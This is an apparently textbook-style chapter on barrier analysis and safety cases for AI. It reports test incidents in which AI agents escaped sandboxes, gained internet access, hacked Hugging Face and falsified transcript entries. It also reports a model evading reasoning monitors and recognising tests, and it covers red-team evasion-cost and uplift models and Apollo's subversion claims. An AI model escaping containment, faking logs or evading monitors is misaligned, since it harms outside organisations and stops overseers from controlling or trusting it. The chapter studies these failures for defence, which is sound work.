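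AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this time the internet connection was deliberate and some safety filters were off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

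Two barriers worked. General network monitoring detected unusual traffic, after which AISI ended the tests. The person the agent had approached also rejected its code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The incident rates at Anthropic and AISI are not comparable, because Anthropic's total covers a large range of past tests in which a model might have gained internet access, while AISI's covers two challenges in which access was certain. Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004 per cent. AISI's was 10 in 122, or 8 per cent, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. Neither figure is a barrier's probability of failure on demand, because neither total counts the demands on a particular barrier.

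### Failures that recur

| Barrier | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Bypassed through unknown flaws | Missing because of a misunderstanding | Absent by design |
| Production safeguards | Off by design | Off by design | Partly off by design |
| Instructions on scope | Clear about the permitted method | No limit on where to search | No list of forbidden actions online |
| Tester's monitoring | Alerts two weeks before the attack, without effective action | No real-time monitoring; found about three months after the first cases | Detected within about three days |
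| Target's defences | Detected the intrusion | At least two of three organisations had not noticed | A person rejected the code |

In all three cases the testers removed production safeguards without replacing them with equally strong protection. The tests therefore relied much more on isolation, which was not strong enough in any of them. The hazard was also greater than in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI gave some agents far more computation for reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the message board.

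Late detection also recurs, but for different reasons. OpenAI received useful alerts but did not act effectively on them, while Anthropic had no real-time monitoring of the relevant logs. Adding a monitor would fix Anthropic's problem but not OpenAI's.

Better instructions might help, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic believes its models probably would not have used the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. But OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about the permitted method and spent days looking for ways around it. Instructions could prevent misunderstandings, but they cannot replace a barrier that works when an agent disregards them.

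OpenAI and Anthropic both treated a test environment as less dangerous than a product, which is probably a shared underlying cause of their failures. Anthropic says a test made up of fictional scenarios may seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and it now wants such environments to meet the same security standard as its other systems. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on its staff's coding agents, while the most persistent model worked on hacking tasks elsewhere. Underestimating the danger of test environments could explain the weak isolation, missing monitoring and slow escalation.

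Stronger test environments would address that cause, but not the models' behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's training results support this. If training continues to reward agents for getting around obstacles, they will try to defeat each new barrier more often and more skilfully.

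### Limits of incident evidence

Three organisations are a small and unrepresentative sample. Every case comes from a cybersecurity test, so they provide little evidence about biological misuse or agents that handle refunds. The cases also came to light close together, partly because one disclosure led Anthropic to look for such cases. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Axios reports that Meta has since disclosed a similar problem in its own testing, which makes coincidence less likely but does not show how common such failures are.

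Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. If OpenAI's on-call staff had received 100 similar alerts that quarter and 99 had been harmless, stopping a test each time would have prevented one attack and caused 99 needless interruptions. OpenAI does not publish the number of alerts, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual the one on 27 June was. It is fairer to judge the staff's decisions by what they knew at the time. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server, so the restart two days later is harder to defend than the original advice.

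Most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible for the tests. Hugging Face provides a useful check on OpenAI because it reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and compared them with its own platform's logs. The joint report is less independent because OpenAI chose its scope, supplied its data and used its findings. When Anthropic published its account, it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

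Agents can make the record of their actions unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, which showed an agent running one command when it had run another. OpenAI says that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI means only that agents did not alter entries after the system had recorded them. An investigator still needs evidence from a source the agent cannot reach, such as the logs of the system under attack.

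Investigators may also have to rely on an AI model when there is too much material for them to read. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. Using a different model, or having people read a random sample in full, would have been a more independent check.

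Finally, incident reports rarely cover barriers that succeed early. If an isolation system stops an agent at its first attempt, there is usually no victim, no public disclosure and no investigation. Counting only published incidents would therefore make isolation look worse than it is. Developers could partly correct this bias by investigating blocked attempts in the same way as breaches, and recording which barrier stopped each attempt and whether another barrier remained behind it.

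## Safety cases that combine the evidence

The retailer now has a bow-tie diagram, some test results, a year of logs and an investigation into one stolen refund. Its managers still have to decide whether to keep the agent running. A *safety case* sets out the argument for that decision. It starts with one claim about how safe the system is in a stated setting, then divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

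The retailer's top claim might be that fraudsters will obtain no more than three wrong refunds a year through the agent, as long as the £100 limit stays in force. That holds only if the diagram includes every pathway to a wrong refund, the barriers fail rarely enough, and they stay switched on. Writing down these conditions exposes three gaps. Gift-card refunds skip the payment hold, nobody has tested the clerk, and an engineer has already left the monitor off after a load test. Any one of these gaps leaves the top claim unsupported, even if it seems minor enough to fix later when considered separately.

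According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The practice has since spread to car making, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Researchers began adapting it to advanced AI in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### A complete example

Clymer and colleagues built their red-team tests into a full safety case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant would give novices real help in causing a large-scale harm, which the paper doesn't specify. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

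The top claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, T. Expected harm is the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability, and T could be measured in deaths or money per year. The developer sets T by assigning numbers to its own risk levels, such as "low". Four other claims support the top claim.

The developer first claims that the assistant can push risk above T only by helping novices along a single pathway. It bases this claim on experts' interpretation of tests of the model's abilities. If the assistant also gave substantial help to skilled groups, the risk could exceed T even with every later step sound, because the red team measured only how long a novice would need on that one pathway.

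The developer also claims that its tests are conservative, meaning that real attackers would need at least as much effort as the red team did. Clymer and colleagues support this claim in the most detail. The developer hires testers with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums for success and gives them no shares in the company. It drops testers who do much worse than the rest. Testers may attempt the harmful requests in any order, so they can pick the easiest, whereas a real attacker would need particular answers at particular times.

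One detail of the test is less clearly conservative. The developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against any bypass it has discovered, and during the test it also retrains them after every three answers a tester obtains. It does this because a tester with a working bypass could otherwise get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, while experts judge that a real novice could use only three answers a day. The extra retraining is fair if that judgement is right, but if novices could use ten answers a day, the red team would face stronger safeguards than real attackers do, and the test would make the assistant look safer than it is.

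The tests also have to show how the model behaves in real use. Clymer and colleagues argue that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That evidence is weaker now, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The misuse case can also rely on a second argument, that a model with hidden goals of its own would have little reason to help novices succeed. A case about loss of control could not use that argument.

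The next claim is that the developer will correct the deployment within one month of finding that risk is rising towards T. The evidence is a set of written policies in which the developer commits not to release an assistant above the threshold, to keep the red team searching after release, and to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes T. A timed drill would be better evidence that the developer can keep these commitments. Clymer and colleagues recommend such drills, but their safety case does not include the results of one.

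The last of the four claims is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the same policies, plus a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. This misses the more common danger, which comes from inside the company. For example, an internal setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for its contractors' traffic.

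In seven places, the evidence in this safety case is an expert assessment. That is reasonable in a template for an invented company, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy risk model with highly uncertain inputs. A real developer would have to say who the experts were, what they had seen and how much they disagreed.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

The red team's results go into the safety case as *evasion-cost curves*, one for each tester. Each curve shows how many harmful requests the assistant has fulfilled after the tester has spent a given amount of time getting round the safeguards. A useless answer counts as 0, one as helpful as the unprotected model's counts as 1, and a partly helpful answer counts as a fraction.

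The shape of the curve is as informative as its height. Suppose one tester gets no requests fulfilled for ten days, then finds a method that gets 40 fulfilled in an afternoon, while another gets two fulfilled every day for twenty days. Both end with 40, but anyone who learns the first tester's method can skip the ten days, while the second tester's results may come from patient rewording that others would have to repeat. The developer combines all the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test, which takes some guesswork if most are still flat when the testers stop.

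The calculation includes the time that account bans add to an attack, which a separate team measures by getting past the identity checks. Some methods of getting past them, such as using stolen documents, are illegal, so experts instead estimate how much time those methods would save an attacker.

Adding the two times together assumes that a ban only delays an attacker. A ban may also make some attackers stop, because the developer can report the worst offenders to the authorities. Clymer and colleagues say the ban test needs to be run only once for a given set of identity checks, but that seems optimistic, because the delay could shrink even if the checks stay the same. If someone starts selling verified accounts, every attacker could buy one in two minutes instead of spending two hours getting one.

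### From time to harm

Whether thirty days of evasion is a lot depends on what attackers could have done with those thirty days. Clymer and colleagues answer this with a model of uplift:

U = R(with the safeguarded assistant) − R(without the assistant)

R = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers who invest different amounts of time, so R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how common it is for attackers to invest t days.

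Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and each success does one unit of harm. The chance of success is 1 per cent without the assistant and 5 per cent with an unprotected one. Getting round the safeguards takes 30 of the 60 days. In the model, an attacker who does this has the same chance of success as someone who spends only 30 days on an attempt with the unprotected assistant, say 2 per cent.

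| Situation | Days left for the work | Chance of success | Harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 1% | 1 | |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Safeguards that take 30 days to evade | 30 | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards that take 15 days to evade | 45 | 3.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The safeguards cut uplift from 4 units to 1. The last row covers the case where the red team missed a method that takes half as long. If the chance of success rises evenly from 2 per cent at 30 days to 5 per cent at 60, the real uplift in that case is two and a half times the estimate.

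The paper's equation for the risk without an assistant appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, although the text defines a separate curve for attackers with no assistant. As printed, the equation gives 5 units of harm a year without the assistant and an uplift of 2 − 5 = −3, which would mean that releasing the assistant reduces harm. With the no-assistant curve, the uplift is 2 − 1 = 1.

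Uplift can also be negative without a misprint. If evasion took 55 of the 60 days, the remaining five days of assisted work might give a 0.2 per cent chance of success, compared with 1 per cent for someone who had ignored the assistant. A few attackers might waste their time this way, but others would give up on the assistant and work alone, so a cautious analyst would treat the uplift as zero.

The model also needs the whole spread of evasion times, not just the mean. Suppose half the attackers already know a bypass and the other half would need all 60 days to find one. The average evasion time is still 30 days, but the first half succeed 5 per cent of the time, while the second half abandon the assistant and succeed 1 per cent of the time. Together they do 3 units of harm, so the uplift is 2 instead of 1.

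### What one shared bypass does

If an attacker publishes a bypass that works on every request, evasion time falls to almost nothing for everybody and uplift returns to 4 units a year. The safeguards had been preventing 3 units a year, so closing the bypass within a month limits the extra harm to about 0.25 units, again assuming an even rise.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a bypass of this kind using example values they chose. Attempts took a long time, so the risk rose gradually and passed the threshold three months after the bypass appeared. A one-month response was fast enough in the simulation, but they warn it would be too slow if a bypass let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

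That result depends heavily on a few of the model's assumptions. One is that the number of attempts stays the same whatever the assistant can do. If news of the bypass tripled the attempts to 300 a year, harm would be 15 units a year, compared with 1 unit without the assistant, so the true increase would be 14 units rather than 4. Entering 300 in the formula would still give the wrong answer, 12, because the formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant.

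The model also assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. But someone with a working bypass could ask every question on the first day and save the answers, and the developer could not take them back by fixing the fault. About 25 attempts would be under way at some point during a 30-day bypass. If all of them got the full benefit, the extra harm would be about 0.7 units instead of 0.25. Attackers who obtained the saved answers later would add to the harm.

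Treating attempts as independent is a similar weakness, because attackers can share methods. The developer can correct for some of this by choosing pessimistic values, and Clymer and colleagues say that all their assumptions can be made conservative. They also warn that overly pessimistic estimates raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit. Their approach suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests, but they concede that it is hard to justify where a handful of answers would be enough to cause harm.

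### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's earlier documents focused on the decision to release a model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each report and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI proposed making the argument much earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because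 each more capable model behaves in new and complex ways.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents should cover. Developers should make sure their training tasks do not reward cheating, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should also use partly trained models to attack the test environment and every service it can reach, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Each measure addresses something that went wrong in the July attack on Hugging Face.

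OpenAI's guidelines say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines also call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. In June and July, people received alerts and let the tests continue or resume. An automatic pause would not stop training if somebody read an alert and wrongly dismissed it.

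*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required every research job involving AI agents to link to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identity number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. If someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests within 35 seconds. It also refuses all requests if it breaks down, so an outage stops the work instead of removing the protection.

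### Four layers and the evidence for each

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The layers cover research, use by staff and public release. The table compares some of the evidence OpenAI has reported for each layer with what an analyst would need to calculate a failure rate.

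| Layer | Evidence reported | Needed for a failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: training the model to act as intended | Fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour | Tests that the model can't recognise |
| Sandboxing: confining the model | Nested barriers without live internet access; a model got out on 20 September | The number of attempts the sandbox has stopped |
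| Blocking safeguards: stopping an action before it takes effect | A reviewing model flagged most dangerous actions when OpenAI tested it after the July attack | Its miss rate when an agent is trying to avoid it |
| Monitoring: finding bad behaviour and alerting staff | An alert within 15 minutes of the September escape | Its results on planted cases, and its false alarms |

The September escape is the best evidence because it was a real incident. A model in training used a fault in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

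This is a great improvement on July, when more than five hours passed between an alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. But by the formula for clean trials, one success in one trial is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. OpenAI has also replayed the July attack with its new monitors running, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The replay is a useful check that the company has fixed a known problem. It is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because the engineers knew what had happened in July when they designed them.

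The 35-second figure also needs care, because it measures time only from when Control Room receives an order to stop. In September, 18 minutes passed before anyone began to consider giving one. A performance standard for the whole barrier would cover the time from the model's first unauthorised action to its last output, including the time people took to decide.

The layers are also not fully independent, because one change in the model can weaken two of them at once. Part of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and thezvi notes that in some tests OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring. The same model was also more likely to recognise when it was being tested, which weakens the evidence for alignment.

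This matters most when staff start to use a model inside the company. During research, the sandbox provides much of the protection. OpenAI says that in internal use, employees can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, so the company relies more on alignment, real-time monitoring and system-level protections. A safety case for training would need new evidence to cover internal use. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

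OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence on how far test results carry over to real use. It describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what one would fear. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests may therefore be good for ranking models, but OpenAI can't treat a test score as a direct measure of the failure rate in real use.

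Unlike the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the four-layer scheme does not lead to a comparison with a numerical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, among other risks. To use such an estimate in a safety case, OpenAI would have to show the inputs and state in advance what level of risk it would accept.

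### Four claims about subversion

Outside assessors are now examining part of OpenAI's argument. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will test:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
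- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors could detect it.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence unless monitors would have noticed an attempt at subversion. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model attempts subversion. If monitors would detect such attempts 90 per cent of the time, a clean record reduces the suspicion to about 1 per cent. If they would detect only 30 per cent of attempts, the same record reduces it to only about 7 per cent. An assessor therefore needs the detection rate to judge how strongly a clean record supports the safety case.

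The claim about training has a similar role. If Apollo found more cases in which training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, the company would need stronger evidence for the other claims than if training had never rewarded this behaviour.

### Anthropic's risk reports

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's earlier commitment to write an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic now makes this kind of argument in its risk reports, where it states the overall level of risk in words and supports that assessment with evidence about the models, the safeguards and any incidents.

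The August 2026 report shows the main strength of the format, because Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk after the classifier gap showed that a claim was false. In the terms used by Clymer and colleagues, this was the claim that safeguards stay in place.

Risk levels like "low" have no stated size, so a reader can't tell how much risk the classifier gap added, or how many more such gaps would have moved the level to "moderate". Redactions also make the risk harder to judge. Outsiders such as METR can check them, but readers then have to rely on the outsiders' judgement without seeing the evidence.

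### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think that most AI safety cases use the name of an established method but leave out much of its content. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have mostly written cases that justify a finished model at release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, so test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety.

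Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues say this record does not support AI safety cases that leave out the methods that produced it.

This criticism applies only partly to the example by Clymer and colleagues, which includes plans for testing and repair throughout deployment. But the example starts with a finished model. An appendix mentions removing dangerous material from training data, but the safety case doesn't use this measure. OpenAI's move to require documents before training continues addresses the criticism more fully. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also supports Feakins and colleagues' point. During limited internal use, a long-running model failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while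 it built new tests.

Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for each stage, such as one for the first phase of training. The July attack is a good example of the problem, because a case covering only one stage would have missed the possible link between the isolation fault in May and the model's later behaviour.

They also disagree with a suggestion by AISI researchers that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They reply that more capable and less transparent systems need safer organisations around them. They seem to be right on this point, because the decision to let OpenAI's test continue in June is hard to explain by technical faults alone.

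A more basic problem is that some safety cases don't explain why their evidence supports their claims. In one AI safety case, Feakins and colleagues found the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence directly beneath it and no reasoning in between. A model's failure on a set of hacking tasks could mean that it lacks the ability, that the testers gave it poor tools or that it deliberately underperformed. The safety case has to include reasons for accepting the first explanation over the others. Clymer and colleagues' case has the same gap wherever the only entry below a claim is "Expert assessment".

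Rushby has also warned about confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion and stop looking when they have enough. Pressure to release a product makes this worse. The result can be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, has suggested that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies more to the AI version of safety cases than to the original.

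The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI developers can't yet calculate from a training plan whether the resulting model will look for ways out of its sandbox, whereas an engine designer can calculate the stress on a blade before anyone builds it. AI developers therefore have to rely more on observing what finished models do. A record of careful decisions during training would strengthen the safety case, but it could not replace tests of the model's behaviour.

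### Writing down the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording a safety case's *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Each defeater stays in the document until someone answers it with evidence or the decision-maker openly accepts it as a remaining doubt. This works against confirmation bias because it gives someone the job of looking for reasons to reject the case.

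The misuse case might include these:

| Claim | Possible defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices on one pathway can push risk above the threshold | The assistant also helps skilled groups | Capability tests with skilled users, run by a second team |
| The red team is at least as good as real attackers | A program can now search for bypasses automatically | Give the red team the same program and repeat the test |
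| The developer will respond within a month | Staff see an alert and decide that it is harmless | An unannounced drill using a planted bypass |
| Safeguards will stay in place | One setting turns off both the filter and its log | Send known forbidden requests through every route each day |

The test in the last row would probably have revealed Anthropic's classifier gap within a day if it had covered the contractors' platforms. But someone still has to think of the right doubts, so a list of defeaters can be as incomplete as a list of threats. A team that wants to finish quickly can also fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer.

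For that reason, it helps if people outside the team write some of them. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four organisations for this kind of work, including Apollo. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

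The four assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

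Those restrictions can make defeaters harder to find. Model checkpoints and training data can show what a model did, but employees are the people most likely to know that a team ignored an alert or switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. They may be unwilling to say so with the company listening.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know which claim lacked support, even without learning what the employee had said.

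## From findings to recommendations and responsibility

The retailer's managers know that their safety case has gaps. They now have to decide how to deal with each one, in what order, and who will do the work. The right repair depends on the kind of gap.

| Finding | Example at the retailer | Recommendation it supports | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing barrier | Gift-card refunds skip the payment hold | Add a barrier or close the pathway | Strengthening barriers on other pathways |
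| Weak barrier | The monitor misses 55 per cent of complaints that use the bank-details story | Improve it, or add a barrier that uses different evidence | Lowering the performance standard until the barrier passes |
| Untested barrier | Nobody has planted false refunds in the clerk's list | Test it, and give it no credit until then | Replacing it without finding out whether it works |
| Shared weakness | Three barriers let refunds pass when the order database is down | Remove the shared cause | Adding a fourth barrier that uses the same database |
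| Barrier without an owner | The database cut-off | Give it to one named role, with a budget | Giving it to a committee |

The simplest way to deal with the missing barrier is to stop paying refunds in gift cards. Extending the payment hold to gift card refunds would also work, but it would give the clerk a longer list to check, which could weaken the hold on bank refunds.

The retailer could remove the shared weakness by having the barriers hold every refund until the order database is back online. Successful attempts would fall from 10.7 in 1,000 to fewer than 1, but honest customers would have to wait.

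Some barriers have two faults. The database cut-off, for example, has neither an owner nor a test. The retailer should appoint an owner first, because otherwise nobody will arrange the test or act on the result.

A recommendation should also be no stronger than its evidence. If a planted refund gets past the clerk, the retailer can conclude that the hold needs improvement. Desk analysis usually supports only a question. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents don't say who can pause a model, so the reasonable recommendation is to ask the developer who can.

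There are some gaps that no single company can close. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes failures to carry out agreed practice from problems on which experts have no scientific consensus. A company that forgot to switch a monitor back on can do so today, but nobody yet has a reliable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested. Telling a developer to "test more thoroughly" would therefore achieve little, and recommending funding for research would be more useful.

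Finally, a recommendation must be specific enough for someone to check whether the company has followed it. "Improve monitoring" is too vague to check, so the analyst could instead write, "By 1 March, the head of security will repeat the fifty staged attacks on the new model, and will suspend the agent if the monitor misses any."

### Choosing what to fix first

Suppose a company has two failure pathways that lead to equally serious harm, and can afford one improvement.

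| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 10 | 2 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harms a year | 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Proposed improvement | Halve the first failure rate, to 0.05 | Add a second barrier that fails half the time |
| Harms a year afterwards | 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Harms prevented a year | 0.25 | 0.5 |

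The new barrier on pathway B prevents twice as much harm as the improvement on pathway A, because each halves the harm on its pathway and B does twice as much harm. A manager who looked only at the number of attempts would start with A, which has five times as many.

Cost can reverse the order. If the new barrier on B costs £40,000 and the improvement to A costs £10,000, the company prevents 0.125 harms for each £10,000 it spends on B and 0.25 for each £10,000 it spends on A.

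Dependence between the barriers on B can also reverse the ranking of the two options. The calculation assumes that the new barrier stops half of the demands that the old one misses. If the two have similar weaknesses and the new barrier misses 80 per cent of those demands, it prevents 0.2 harms a year, less than the improvement to A. The two options prevent the same number of harms when the new barrier misses 75 per cent.

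The case for B is stronger because attackers could switch pathways. If the people behind A's ten attempts discover that B has only one barrier and switch to it, B will face 12 demands and produce 6 harms a year. The new barrier would then prevent 3 of those harms, and the improvement to A would prevent none. The company should therefore consider how many demands a weak pathway could attract, as well as how many it gets now.

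### When a test is the better purchase

The failure rate of 0.5 for B's existing barrier might be a guess. Suppose its owner thinks the barrier is equally likely to fail on 1 demand in 10 or on 9 in 10. The average is still 0.5, but the right decision is different in each case. Each harm costs £100,000, and the second barrier costs £45,000 a year.

| Existing barrier fails on | Harms prevented by a second barrier | Value | Gain after paying for it |
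|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 10 | 0.1 a year | £10,000 | −£35,000 |
| 9 demands in 10 | 0.9 a year | £90,000 | £45,000 |

If the company buys the second barrier without testing the first, it gains £5,000 a year on average. If it tests first and buys only when the first barrier is found to be bad, it gains £45,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £22,500. The test is therefore worth up to £17,500 in the first year. Five planted demands would be enough to correctly tell a good barrier from a bad one more than 99 per cent of the time.

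A test has no value for this decision if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. If the second barrier cost only £5,000, it would be worth buying even in the better case, and the company should install it without waiting for a test.

Testing also takes time. If a barrier prevents 0.5 harms a year, installing it a month late allows about 0.04 more harms, at a cost of £4,000. That delay is acceptable here but would not be if the harm were a pandemic, in which case the company should close the pathway until it has the test result.

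### What a barrier owner needs

In the process industries, each barrier owner has a performance standard to meet and a set interval for testing the barrier. The company also decides in advance what happens when the barrier isn't working. Many oil and gas operators keep a *manual of permitted operations*, which lists the work that may continue while a given safeguard is out of service, so a supervisor with a deadline doesn't have to decide on the spot whether the work is safe enough.

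For the retailer's action monitor, the entry might read:

- **Owner:** the head of security.
- **Performance standard:** the monitor halts at least 95 of 100 staged attacks before an unauthorised step runs.
- **Test interval:** every three months, and before any change to the agent's model.
- **When the monitor is down:** the agent stops automatically, and only the head of security may restart it.

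The test interval determines how long a silent fault lasts. If the monitor fails silently once every two years and staff check it once a year, each fault lasts six months on average, so the monitor is off for about a quarter of the time. If the system sends a harmless test complaint every morning, the monitor is off for about six hours a year. The daily check shows only that the monitor is running, so the retailer still needs the staged attacks to measure how well it works.

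Owners also need the power to stop work. If the head of security has to ask the sales director for permission to suspend the agent, the sales director effectively controls the barrier. Suspending the agent must also be practical, so the retailer should keep some staff who can answer complaints by hand.

### Dividing duties across the supply chain

The retailer buys its model from one company, rents computers from another and may hire a third to test the agent. The table shows a proposed division of duties, based on what each organisation can control.

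| Organisation | Barriers it can own | Evidence it should give others | What it should be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans | Test results for each model version, and notice of changes | Training, release or a customer's access |
| Deployer, such as the retailer | Permission gateway, refund limit, payment hold | Demands, failures and false alarms in use | Its own agent |
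| Evaluator | Isolation of its tests, limits on what a tested model can reach | Methods, time spent, safeguards switched off | Any test that leaves its scope |
| Infrastructure provider | Network isolation, computing quotas | Outages, access records and changes to settings | Jobs and connections |
| Regulator | Slow barriers, such as conditions on release | Lessons from incidents at all companies | Release or operation, where the law allows |

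A regulator's main job is to check that the other organisations keep their barriers working and to tell each of them about failures elsewhere, because it can't block a fraudulent refund in the second before it goes through.

A barrier is most likely to be left without an owner when two organisations contribute to it. Anthropic's tests were not isolated because Anthropic and its supplier misunderstood each other about internet access. A contract could prevent this by making one of them the barrier's owner and requiring it to check every route out of the test environment before each test. The other could still do part of the work.

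The retailer, as deployer, depends on the developer to report changes, such as a new classifier, that make the retailer's test results out of date. The developer learns from the retailer how its own safeguards perform against real fraudsters.

An evaluator has to own the barriers around its own tests but should not own the barriers it assesses. For example, a testing company that also ran the retailer's action monitor would have a reason to report that the monitor works well.

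The table leaves out organisations that never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's test, yet its defences became the last barrier on the pathway. Such an organisation can't negotiate a contract in advance, so it depends on the law for prompt warning and compensation.

### What laws and commitments require

By late 2026, several laws and voluntary commitments cover parts of a barrier analysis for the most advanced AI.

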